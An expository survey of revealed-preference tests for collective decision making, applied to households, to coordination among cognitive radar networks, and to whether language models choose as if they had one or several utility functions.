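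An existing test for such behaviour checks the first-order conditions of this game, which relate small changes in spending to their effects on utility. For a single buyer, Afriat's theorem guarantees that data meeting the corresponding conditions fit the model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that this guarantee fails here, because some data meet the conditions although no equilibrium of the game could produce them. With one good and three periods, any purchases pass the test if the price falls twice, by a larger factor the first time. Evidence from this test that people have changing selves is therefore weaker than it looks.

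### How many members?

The test is not a reliable way to count a household's decision makers, even if two fit its purchases better than one, because a model with T members can explain any record of T observations, including one that a computer generated at random. In such a model, each observation has its own member, whose utility from a bundle is the bundle's cost at that observation's prices. That member consumes the whole chosen bundle at that observation and nothing at the others. No affordable bundle costs more than the chosen one, so the member could not do better. Each outcome is also efficient, because helping anyone else would mean taking something from that member.

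Adding members to a household model never worsens its fit, because an extra member can always be assigned nothing. An economist can therefore report only the smallest number of members that fits the data, and this number never falls as observations are added.

One decision maker is enough to explain the choices of a household that satisfies GARP, but more than one person may still have made them. Ana and Ben satisfied GARP even when her share of the money rose from 10 to 90 percent. In the Russian sample, the smallest number of decision makers that could explain the choices would be one for 117 couples and two for the other 31, although every household had two adults. The rank condition also gives only a lower bound on the number of decision makers.

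Even this lower bound holds only if the members are efficient and have stable tastes, and if the data are accurate. No two efficient members could have made the purchases in the selfish couple's four-week record, but three could, with one deciding in weeks 1 and 4, another in week 2 and the third in week 3. The economist would conclude that the household had at least three members when it had two.

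One person's choices can also look like those of three people. In an example adapted from Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, someone likes cake best, then ice cream, fruit, salad and yoghurt, but rules out some options before choosing. They rule out cake if yoghurt is on the menu, and both cake and ice cream if salad is.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Cake, ice cream, fruit | Cake |
| Cake, ice cream, fruit, yoghurt | Ice cream |
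| Cake, ice cream, fruit, yoghurt, salad | Fruit |

One person made all three choices by following one fixed rule. But every menu includes all three chosen desserts, so each choice contradicts the other two, and a model that assigns each menu to one decision maker would need three different decision makers.

### Evidence from outside the purchases

Distribution factors are the most useful evidence for distinguishing a couple from a single decision maker. If a couple's purchases change when the government pays a benefit to Ana instead of Ben, it probably matters who has the money, because the switch should not affect one person's changing moods or the errors in a survey.

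That does not show that the couple is efficient. The usual test is whether several factors change purchases in the same proportions, but selfish partners can also pass it if the factors affect only how the couple's income is divided, because their purchases then depend on a single number, Ana's share. A factor that changes neither partner's income is more informative. For example, a new divorce law can change the bargaining power of partners who negotiate, but partners who simply spend their own money have little reason to buy different things unless they start saving for a divorce.

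The timing of a change helps show whether partners committed to fixed weights when they married. Those weights can reflect anything the partners knew at the time, but a later surprise should not change them. If an unexpected reform shifts power between people who are already married, their weights were not fixed.

Assignable quantities raised the power of both tests in the Russian data. Those quantities were guesses based on singles, so surveys that record each partner's own spending, like the Dutch one Gauthier used, provide better evidence. Data on who pays for shared goods would also help. If both partners regularly contribute to the heating, for example, the noncooperative model requires each to value another unit of heating at the full market price.

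Observing the members choosing alone can show whether each is consistent. If Ana violates GARP when she shops for herself, bargaining is a less convincing explanation for the couple's violations. Cherchye and colleagues suggest studying groups in the laboratory, where researchers can collect information on each person as well as on the group. The same people could choose alone and together from the same budgets, and the experimenter could decide how much money each one controls. The results might not carry over to households, because strangers who share a small budget for an hour have less reason to cooperate than a couple does.

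## Testing whether a network of sensors is coordinated

*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applies the collective test to several radars that track one target, such as a drone. The radars are cognitive, meaning they adapt their signals to the information they have gathered about the target. The target intercepts some of these signals, and its operator wants to know whether the radars are coordinating and what each one's objective is.

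| Household | Radar network |
|---|---|
| Member | Radar |
| Price vector | The target's manoeuvres, α |
| Quantities a member consumes | A radar's output, β |
| Total spending | The network's limit on power |
| Assignable quantity | The part of a radar's output that the target intercepts |
| Pareto weight | The priority the network gives to a radar's objective |

In each round t, the target manoeuvres and the radars respond. The vector αₜ measures how erratically the target moves in each direction, and the vector βᵐₜ measures how precisely radar m observes it in each direction. More precision takes more power. (Formally, αₜ lists the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the target's random motion, and βᵐₜ lists those of the inverse covariance matrix of radar m's measurement noise.) The radars coordinate if their precision vectors in every round maximize a weighted sum of their objectives,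 Σₘ μᵐₜ Uᵐ(βᵐ), subject to αₜ·Σₘ βᵐ ≤ 1. Each radar's objective depends only on its own precision, so in household terms every good is private and no member cares what the others consume.

### Where the linear budget comes from

Krishnamurthy derives the connection between manoeuvres and prices from the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements into a running estimate of a target's position and speed. The precision of this estimate settles at a level that depends on α and β. Krishnamurthy assumes that a radar has only enough resources to reach a certain precision. Because precision rises with β, he concludes that this limit is equivalent to α·β ≤ 1. He also interprets α·β as a signal-to-noise ratio with an upper limit. A limit on power alone would not turn manoeuvres into prices, because each watt would use up the same amount of the limit however the target moves.

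The derivation is not convincing. Precision rises with β, so more output uses up more of the limit, but this does not show that a radar can trade output in one direction for output in another at a constant rate. The effect of α also has the wrong sign. In a one-dimensional filter with every parameter equal to 1, the precision is 0.62. Doubling β, the radar's output, raises it to 0.73, but doubling α, the randomness of the target's motion, lowers it to 0.37. A cap on precision would therefore allow the radars more output when the target moves erratically, whereas α·β ≤ 1 allows them less.

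The linear budget is better treated as an assumption about the radars' resources, which an analyst who knows the true limit can drop. Krishnamurthy describes Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli's extension of Afriat's theorem, which covers nonlinear budgets and still needs only linear programming, though the objectives it reconstructs may not be concave.

### The test and the reconstructed objectives

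In the 2022 version, the target observes the network's total output and part of each radar's output. Snow and colleagues use the mixed-integer program for private goods to look for a suitable division of the total among the radars. They tested it on three simulated radars over ten rounds, with two directions of motion. The prices were random numbers between 0.1 and 1.1, and the target intercepted a random fraction of each output, between 10 and 100 percent. The coordinated network passed, as did five of 100 networks whose outputs were random numbers between 0 and 1.

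That is much better than in the Russian household study, where almost every random household passed the general test. But the test's power comes entirely from the intercepted signals, because total output in only two directions can never contradict the collective model, just as a household's purchases of only two goods can't.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, assume instead that the target observes every radar's full output. No division remains to be found, and the test becomes a linear program. The network passes if each radar m has numbers uᵐₜ and positive numbers λᵐₜ such that, for every pair of rounds s and t,

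uᵐₛ − uᵐₜ ≤ λᵐₜ αₜ·(βᵐₛ − βᵐₜ).

These are Afriat's inequalities, written once for each radar. A solution also gives an objective for each radar, as it does for a single buyer. The target can use these objectives to predict the efficient responses to a new manoeuvre, one for each choice of weights.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, reverse the roles, so that a radar tests a group of drones. The radar's signal supplies the prices, the drones' manoeuvres are the quantities, and the budget limits how precisely the radar can track the group. They suggest estimating the weights from the drones' next response to find out which drone leads, but this would require further information because the data do not fix the units of each drone's objective. For example, doubling one drone's reconstructed objective and halving its weight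 changes none of the predictions.

### Detecting coordination in noisy signals

An exact test would reject a coordinated network whenever measurement noise pushed an output slightly out of line. The 2023 paper therefore adds a statistical detector, whose null hypothesis is that the radars are coordinating. It has three steps:

1. For each radar, find the smallest allowance Φ for which the inequalities hold after adding Φ to every cost difference αₜ·(βᵐₛ − βᵐₜ). The test statistic is the largest of these allowances across the radars.
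2. Simulate the measurement noise many times. In each simulation, compute Ψ, the largest value of αₜ·(εᵐₜ − εᵐₛ) across all radars and pairs of rounds, where ε is the noise in an output.
3. Calculate the fraction of simulations in which Ψ exceeds the test statistic. Accept coordination if this fraction is above a chosen threshold γ, and reject it otherwise.

The allowance works like Afriat's efficiency index, but it is an absolute amount instead of a percentage. Suppose a radar with a budget of 1 makes inconsistent choices in two rounds. It could have saved 0.20 in the first round by producing the second round's output, and 0.05 in the second by producing the first round's output. Ignoring savings of up to 0.05 removes the inconsistency, so the allowance is 0.05. If Ψ exceeds 0.05 in 60 of 500 simulations, the fraction is 12 percent, which is above γ = 5 percent, so the detector accepts coordination.

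If the radars are coordinating, the detector wrongly rejects coordination with probability at most γ, provided the analyst has simulated the right noise. The true outputs of coordinating radars satisfy the inequalities with no allowance. Noise can change a cost difference by at most Ψ, so an allowance of Ψ is always enough for the noisy outputs, and the test statistic cannot exceed Ψ. The detector rejects only if the statistic is in the top fraction γ of simulated values of Ψ. The actual Ψ must then be in that top fraction too, which happens with probability γ.

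Enough noise can hide any contradiction, so a statistic no larger than Ψ doesn't prove that the radars are coordinating. The 2023 paper wrongly states this converse as well, but the 2025 paper keeps only the valid direction. The bound on false alarms doesn't depend on the converse, but there is no bound on the probability of accepting a network that isn't coordinating. The test is also easy to pass, because Ψ is the largest of many noise differences (270 with three radars and ten rounds). Snow and Krishnamurthy call the detector optimal in the sense that it gives fewer false alarms than detectors with a larger test statistic, but a detector that accepted every network would give no false alarms at all.

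Both papers simulate three radars over ten rounds, with 500 draws of the noise, and compare coordinated radars with radars whose outputs are random. In the 2023 paper, the fraction from step 3 was consistently higher for the coordinated network, but it fell to zero as the noise disappeared. Exactly coordinated outputs should give the opposite result, because they need no allowance. Small numerical errors in the simulated outputs could explain the fall, since even a tiny allowance exceeds Ψ when there is almost no noise. In the 2025 paper, over 300 simulations, the fraction stayed at 1 for the coordinated network at every noise level and rose with the noise for the random outputs. Neither paper gives an error rate for the detector at a stated threshold. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 when there is little noise. This worked in their simulation, but the guarantee then permits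 false alarms almost all the time.

The simulated objectives also fit the theory poorly, because it assumes concave objectives. If β₁ and β₂ are a radar's outputs in the two directions, the three objectives are β₁β₂, β₁ + β₂ and √β₁·β₂. Doubling a radar's output multiplies the first by 4 and the third by 2.8, so the network gains by concentrating its power. An exact solution gives the whole budget to one of the three radars in each round. The simulated network should therefore be a situation-dependent dictatorship, even though the papers assume that every radar always transmits.

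Unlike an economist, the target can choose the prices. For a single radar, Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that uses this to make wrong acceptances rarer. It simulates responses that violate GARP, estimates how often they pass the test because of noise, and adjusts the planned manoeuvres step by step to reduce that rate.

### Reconstructing objectives from noisy signals

Noise also distorts the reconstructed objectives, sometimes badly. The simple remedy is to use the numbers u and λ that go with the smallest allowance. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) instead accounts for signals somewhat different from the recorded ones. It considers every probability distribution of signals within a certain Wasserstein distance of the record and chooses the u and λ that minimize the expected allowance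 under the worst of these distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

This creates infinitely many constraints, one for each possible set of signals. The algorithm starts with a few constraints, solves the problem, finds the set of signals whose constraint the solution violates most, adds that constraint and repeats. For three radars and five rounds, the theoretical limit on repetitions is on the order of 11³², but about ten were enough in simulations.

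Snow and Krishnamurthy measured the error as the largest gap between the efficient outputs under the true objectives and those under the reconstructed ones. Over 100 simulations with concave objectives, the robust method reduced the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.46, while the average error rose slightly, from 0.063 to 0.069. In the 2025 paper, which returns to the non-concave objectives, the worst-case error fell by a smaller proportion, from about 6.5 to 5.7, and the average error also fell, from about 6.0 to 5.1. These errors barely changed when the variance of the noise rose from 0.5 to 3. The noise may already have obscured the signals at the lowest variance, where its standard deviation of 0.7 was about as large as a typical output.

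### Would independent radars pass?

In the tutorial *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025), coordination means that agents give up gains that would come at another's expense, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each agent acts in its own interest. The other 2025 paper presents the test as a way to determine whether drones are coordinating or following independent policies.

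The test cannot distinguish a coordinated network from a set of radars that optimize independently. Its inequalities for one radar share only the prices with those for the others. If each radar has its own power supply, has never communicated with the others, and does the best it can for itself, then each satisfies its own Afriat inequalities and the network passes. The network is also Pareto efficient, for the same reason that a couple is efficient when each partner spends their own money on private goods.

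The simulations do not reveal this problem because their uncoordinated radars choose at random. A low pass rate for random outputs shows that the test can distinguish radars that optimize from those that do not. The simulations should instead compare coordinated radars with radars that optimize separately, all of which would pass without noise. Observing only part of each output does not help, because the true division of the total would still satisfy the inequalities.

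Evidence of coordination would have to come from how the radars divide the budget. An analyst who sees every output can calculate what each radar spends. If one radar's spending falls whenever another's rises, and the total stays at the same limit, a shared budget is a plausible explanation. The inequalities don't use this evidence, since whether they hold doesn't depend on how much the network spends in total.

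### What fixed weights would require

The 2022 paper and Krishnamurthy's monograph let the weights change from round to round, as in the household model. The theorem in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers uses one set of weights for all rounds, which appears to be a stricter requirement, yet its necessary and sufficient condition is the same set of separate inequalities. The tutorial attributes this theorem to the work on households, where the weights can vary.

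With fixed weights, the separate inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for coordination. The example of Ana and Ben, whose budget shares changed from 90 and 10 percent to 10 and 90 percent, also applies to two radars with a budget of 100.

| | Prices | Radar A's output | Radar B's output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 1 | 40.5, 9 | 0.5, 9 | 41, 18 |
| Round 2 | 1, 2 | 9, 0.5 | 9, 40.5 | 18, 41 |

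Each radar's outputs satisfy GARP, because radar A's second output was feasible in round 1 but its first output was not feasible in round 2, and the reverse is true for radar B. But the network's total output violates GARP, as the couple's purchases did, so no network with fixed weights could have produced it.

The correct condition replaces the separate numbers λᵐₜ with a single λₜ that all the radars share in round t:

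uᵐₛ − uᵐₜ ≤ λₜ αₜ·(βᵐₛ − βᵐₜ).

If the weights are fixed, an extra unit of budget must add the same amount to the weighted sum whichever radar receives it. After each objective is rescaled by its weight, this amount is λₜ. This stricter condition can still be checked with a linear program. Summing its inequalities across the radars gives Afriat's inequalities for the network's total output, so the network as a whole must satisfy GARP.

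Passing even the corrected test would not prove coordination. Eisenberg's result on fixed incomes implies that independent radars with constant power budgets and homogeneous objectives choose exactly what a network with fixed weights would choose. All three objectives in the 2023 simulation are homogeneous, so three independent radars with those objectives and constant budgets would also pass.

### Testing for equilibrium instead

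The tests above leave out any effect of one radar's output on another's objective. This is a strange omission for radars that track the same target, since they might share what they learn. Krishnamurthy's monograph includes a test that allows such effects. It checks whether the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium of a potential game, in which a single function, the potential, rises whenever any agent gains by changing only its own action. If the potential is smooth and strictly concave, the equilibrium is the point that maximizes it. In one application, malicious agents choose their distances from a field of sensors based partly on each other's positions, while harmless agents move at random.

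Each agent has its own budget here. By a theorem of Rahul Deb, the record fits an equilibrium of a game with a concave potential if there are numbers φₜ and positive numbers λᵐₜ such that, for every pair of rounds,

φₛ − φₜ ≤ Σₘ λᵐₜ αₜ·(βᵐₛ − βᵐₜ).

Krishnamurthy values potential games because data can refute them, whereas a more general game might fit any record. But the test for a potential game is easier to pass than the test for coordination. If every radar satisfies its own Afriat inequalities, adding them up gives a solution to the potential-game test, with φₜ equal to the sum of the uᵐₜ. So when the analyst sees all the outputs, any network that passes as coordinated also passes as a group of self-interested players in equilibrium.

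The reverse is not true. Apart from ties in cost, one radar that satisfies GARP is enough for the whole network to pass, so a network can fail only if every radar violates GARP. The consistent radar's inequalities have a solution with some slack, and the analyst can choose λ's for the other radars small enough that their contradictions never use up that slack. The test then treats the radars that violate GARP as responding to what the consistent one does.

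## Whether language models choose as if they had one utility function

A language model produces a single stream of answers and has no obvious members, unlike a radar network, whose transmitters can be treated as members. Most researchers have therefore begun with the simpler question of whether a model's choices fit even one utility function.

### Dividing points between two goods

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on GPT-3.5. In each of 25 rounds, they gave the model 100 points to divide between two goods, changing the prices from round to round. They then checked the choices against GARP and calculated Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 when the choices are fully consistent. They repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to the chooser and to a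 stranger, and meat and tomatoes.

GPT-3.5 fully satisfied GARP in 81 to 95 of the 100 repetitions, depending on the setting. Its average index was at least 0.997 in every setting, while people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

This consistency depended on how the researchers presented the choices. When they stated how many points one unit cost, instead of how many units one point bought, the average index fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, although the budgets were the same. When they offered a list of 11 divisions instead of a free choice, it fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People's consistency also fell in some settings, but by less.

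Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave similar tasks to four newer models. The table compares these models' average efficiency indices with the earlier results.

| Chooser | Two risky assets | Payments to self and other |
|---|---|---|
| People (2023 study) | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023 study) | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
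| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

The two small models, Qwen and Llama, became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply or choose from a list. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did equally well whether they made the decisions in one reply or one at a time. Either way, the models could refer back to their earlier answers, so the scores do not show whether they would choose the same way in separate conversations.

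### What two goods can and cannot show

These GARP tests are good at detecting random choice. Chen and colleagues found that 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. In the Russian study, by contrast, almost no households choosing at random would have failed the collective test.

Revealed-preference tests are much weaker against a chooser that follows a simple rule. A program that always spent 50 points on each good would score a perfect 1, because its purchases fit the utility function that multiplies the two quantities. GPT-3.5's rule was slightly more complicated. Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that when one good cost half as much as the other, GPT-3.5 spent about twice as much on the cheaper one. This also fits one utility function, but a model could apply it as a formula without weighing what the goods are.

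With two goods, any contradiction includes a conflict between a pair of choices, and 25 budgets give only 300 pairs. More goods and more budgets create more opportunities for a contradiction. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. The participants and tasks differed from those in the 2023 study, so the lower average only suggests that the test was harder. Still, a language model's near-perfect score on the easier test may not carry over to a harder one. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes a similar point and adds that richer tests are easy to run on language models, which can answer far more questions than people can.

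With only two goods, testing a language model on more budgets does not help determine whether it has several decision makers, because any set of choices between the two goods is consistent with the two-member collective model.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) went beyond two goods by using answers to five moral questions instead, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The models rated their agreement from 0 to 5, but a "budget" limited which combinations of answers they could give, so stronger agreement with one statement could require weaker agreement with another. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 permitted combinations.

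The models did not satisfy GARP exactly, so Seror compared each one with random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 percent of the random records. About two would be expected to do so by chance if all 39 had chosen randomly, so some of the models probably had fairly stable moral preferences. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at that level. One of the seven was Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, so the result does not seem to depend much on general ability. The short lists may have caused some violations by leaving out the answers a consistent model would have given.

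### Assigned roles and dollar values

Models might also become inconsistent when a user tells them to play a role. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, assigned different roles to o1-mini, an OpenAI model, and gave it two-good budget tasks. The average efficiency index was 0.127 for a "biotechnology expert" and 0.298 for an "economist", compared with 0.916 and 0.850 in two runs with a basic role.

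These numbers are hard to accept as evidence about preferences. With two goods, an index of 0.127 is possible only if relative prices changed by a factor of at least 62 between two rounds and the agent still moved towards whichever good had become more expensive. Misread prices or errors in recording the answers could produce the same result. The basic agents also violated GARP often, with 99 and 70 violations in Wen's count, compared with 88 for the biotechnology expert and 100 for the economist. Wen also gives GPT an index of 0.873 and attributes that figure to Chen and colleagues, whose main experiment found at least 0.997. Wang and colleagues assigned their four models various ages, education levels, occupations and other characteristics and found no significant effect on consistency, although the roles changed the models' preferences.

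Andrews recommends keeping the same role throughout each set of questions, because there is no clear reason why a model's answers in one role should agree with its answers in another. If an analyst pooled the answers a model gave as an economist with those it gave as a biologist, the combined answers could look like those of two people taking turns, even if the model's preferences were stable within each role.

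Stronger evidence comes from asking for the same information in two ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also showed the models two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

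Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to 400 dollars for one flight and 350 for another, and the flights cost 370 and 330. The first flight is worth 30 dollars more than its price and the second 20 dollars more, so the second would have to be 10 dollars cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model is asked what price would make the second flight equally attractive and answers that it could cost 15 dollars more, its answers to the two questions favour different flights.

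Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and tested whether any set of dollar values for the items could explain the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, by type of item and description of the person. The test rejected a single set of values in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons.

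This is a stricter test than GARP, because the models had to agree on amounts of money, not just on which option was better. It also concerns their estimates of another person's preferences. There was no human comparison group, and people are known to give inconsistent answers when asked about money in different ways.

The results also do not suggest that the models had several utility functions. Suppose a model answered half the time with Ana's dollar values and half the time with Ben's. If Ana valued the first flight at 400 dollars and Ben valued it at 300, the model's average answer would be 350. Its average answers to the comparison questions would match these averages too, so one set of values would fit both kinds of answer. Ford and colleagues' test would reject such a model only if the share of answers based on Ana's values changed with the question. A simpler explanation of the results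 is that the wording of the question affects the answer.

### Several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested language models directly for several sets of preferences. They asked seven models to pick one item from each pair in four tasks: the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more inhabitants, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. They gave every model each pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the items.

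A model with a single preference ordering can still contradict itself occasionally by mistake. But if its errors are of the same kind for every item, then when it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found violations of this rule that were too large to be due to chance in nearly all combinations of model and task. The rule also failed when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

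Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A model can also break the rule without a cycle. For example, it would do so if it chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent, but the ranking A, B, C would still match its usual choice in every pair. A single ordering could produce these numbers if the model erred more often on some pairs than on others.

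Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several consistent orderings. Three orderings are enough to produce a cycle. If a third of the answers come from the ordering A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B, the model will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often.

To test this idea, they fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings. Ordering k produces an answer with probability πₖ, and then favours item i over item j with probability

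αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)·σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ).

Here θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ordering k, αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random, and σ is a function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The fitted model then predicted choices within pairs that had been left out of the fitting. In most combinations of model and task, several orderings predicted these choices at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for the jokes and the cities.

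Weighted by how often each one was used, the number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5. In 9 of the 28 combinations the fit produced effectively one ordering, even though the earlier test had detected systematic inconsistencies there too, so something other than a mixture must explain those cases. Several orderings also don't always mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, which suggests confused knowledge about Denver.

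Prompt artifacts can also imitate several orderings, because a model whose ranking shifts with the wording or order of the options will look as if it has two. Some inconsistency remained when wording and order were fixed, so these effects do not explain all of it, but the fitted mixture does not adjust for them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar results, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

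### When one ranking is enough

In other tasks, one ranking predicts a model's choices very well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. They fitted one ranking for each model in each of four subject areas and used it to predict choices they had not used to fit it. Accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889.

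This conflicts less directly with the evidence for several orderings than it seems to, because accuracy measures how often the ranking predicts the chosen option, while Chawla and colleagues tested how often a model makes each choice. In the example with 90, 90 and 70 percent, one ranking predicts every usual choice, but the frequencies still break the rule. The subjects also differed. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether a second ranking would have improved their predictions.

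They found that the rankings had little influence outside the choice task. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. When the model ranked that outcome highly, judges preferred its text to one written for a low-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the model to make an effort raised the figure to 77 percent. A utility function that fits a model's choices between outcomes may therefore reveal little about what it does in other tasks.

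Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also found coherent preferences in choices between investments with different expected returns and risks. The twelve models they tested almost always ranked the investments transitively and avoided any with a lower return and a higher risk than another. All were averse to risk, though to different degrees. But changing an investment's position in the list or adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These shifts rarely changed the choice unless two options were almost equally attractive.

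That may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. A model can look consistent when one option is clearly better, and inconsistent when the options are close enough that their position or wording affects its choice. According to Andrews, the broader claim that larger models develop coherent values is contested because later tests have found substantial inconsistencies.

### A mixture is not a compromise

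Several preference orderings can combine either as a mixture, where each choice comes from a single ordering, which can vary between choices, or as an efficient compromise, where every choice reflects the preferences of all the members. Chiappori's model describes an efficient compromise of this kind when both Pareto weights are positive.

Suppose Ana and Ben eat out together every week. The table gives the utility each of them gets from three restaurants.

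| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Steak | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pizza | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If they toss a coin to decide who chooses, they will have sushi half the time and steak the other half. If they instead maximize the equally weighted sum of their utilities, they will have pizza every week. Pizza is neither person's favourite, so no mixture of their two orderings would lead them to choose it from all three.

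Each choice made by coin toss is efficient on its own, because any other restaurant would make that week's winner worse off. But over many weeks the coin gives each of them an average utility of 5, when both could have had 8. A mixture can therefore be wasteful even if every choice passes the test for efficiency.

Chawla and colleagues tested for a mixture. In their formula, one preference ordering alone decides each answer, and the weights determine only how often each ordering decides. Their description of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" whose weighted aggregate produces each answer sounds more like a compromise. The other studies tested or fitted a single utility function, so none of them tested for an efficient compromise.

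The high accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found for one ranking is compatible with several members who compromise with fixed weights. Like a couple whose Pareto weights never change, these members would look like a single decision maker, so their compromise would be hard to find in the data.

Questions with two options make it even harder to tell one decision maker from several. If Ana and Ben choose pizza over sushi, Ben could have made that choice alone, and if they choose pizza over steak, Ana could have. At least one member could have made any efficient choice between two options alone. A single choice can show a compromise only if there are more than two options or something to divide, such as a budget.

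The mixture has more in common with a situation-dependent dictatorship, in which one member decides everything at each observation. Both explain contradictions by a change in who decides. The dictatorship condition allows either member to decide at any observation, as long as each member's own choices are consistent. The mixture is stricter about who decides, since it draws an ordering with the same probabilities for every question, but it is more lenient about mistakes, which it treats as random errors. An analyst can test the dictatorship condition with one answer to each question, but needs many answers to test the mixture's probabilities, usually including repeated answers to the same question.

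## Designing a collective test for a composite AI system

Questions with two options cannot show a compromise between several members, so a collective test needs a budget that the members can divide. No published study appears to have given a language-model system such a budget and applied CARP or the mixed-integer test to its choices. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) is among the closest precedents, along with the radar tests. It tests whether a single language-model agent maximizes one utility function when attention is costly. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest applying their own test to base stations that share radio spectrum, vehicles that drive as a team, and generators on a power grid, but not to language models.

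A composite AI system can be a team of models or a single neural network. The members of a team are known because the designer gives each model an objective and a claim on a common budget. For a single network, the existence of separate members is a hypothesis about what produces its answers.

### Teams with assigned objectives

A designer who knows every objective can check efficiency directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had pairs of language models negotiate over five issues, each with five possible settlements. Each model had a private table of points. With only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible agreements, the researchers could list them all and find the Pareto-efficient ones.

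The models agreed in 96.2 percent of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7 percent of their agreements were efficient. The average agreement lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same settlement on one issue, but 76.6 percent of agreements did not include it. Agreements drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have been efficient 1.1 percent of the time and lost an average of 24.1 percent of the value.

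Other negotiating models did better, but still not well. When models traded as buyers and sellers in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached the Pareto frontier in 21.2 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 percent. Fixed rules, such as those of an auction, can help. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two models, and every outcome was efficient. One model always bid its true value, while the other did so in 3.3 percent of trials.

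Efficiency is therefore a doubtful assumption for models that bargain in free conversation. A revealed-preference test is still worth running on teams because their objectives are known. Experimenters can check whether the test gives the right answer there before they try it on a network whose members are unknown.

### Subagents inside one network

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory of what such hidden members could be. They represent each subagent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and take log Pᵢ(o) as its utility from outcome o. They chose the logarithm because training rewards a network for giving high log-probability to the text it should predict. The subagents combine by logarithmic pooling:

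P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … / Z,

where the weights βᵢ add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, as in Chiappori's model. If the weights are fixed, the network has a single utility function.

The alternative is linear pooling, which averages the probabilities. This is the mixture in which a random draw picks one subagent to decide.

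Lee and colleagues ask when every subagent gains from joining the composite. A subagent gains if its average utility is higher under the composite's distribution P than under its own distribution. Suppose two subagents, Ana and Ben, have equal weights and are choosing a restaurant.

| | Sushi | Steak | Pizza | Ana's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 16% | 1% | 83% | −0.49 |
| Ben alone | 1% | 16% | 83% | |
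| Logarithmic pool | 4.4% | 4.4% | 91.2% | −0.45 |
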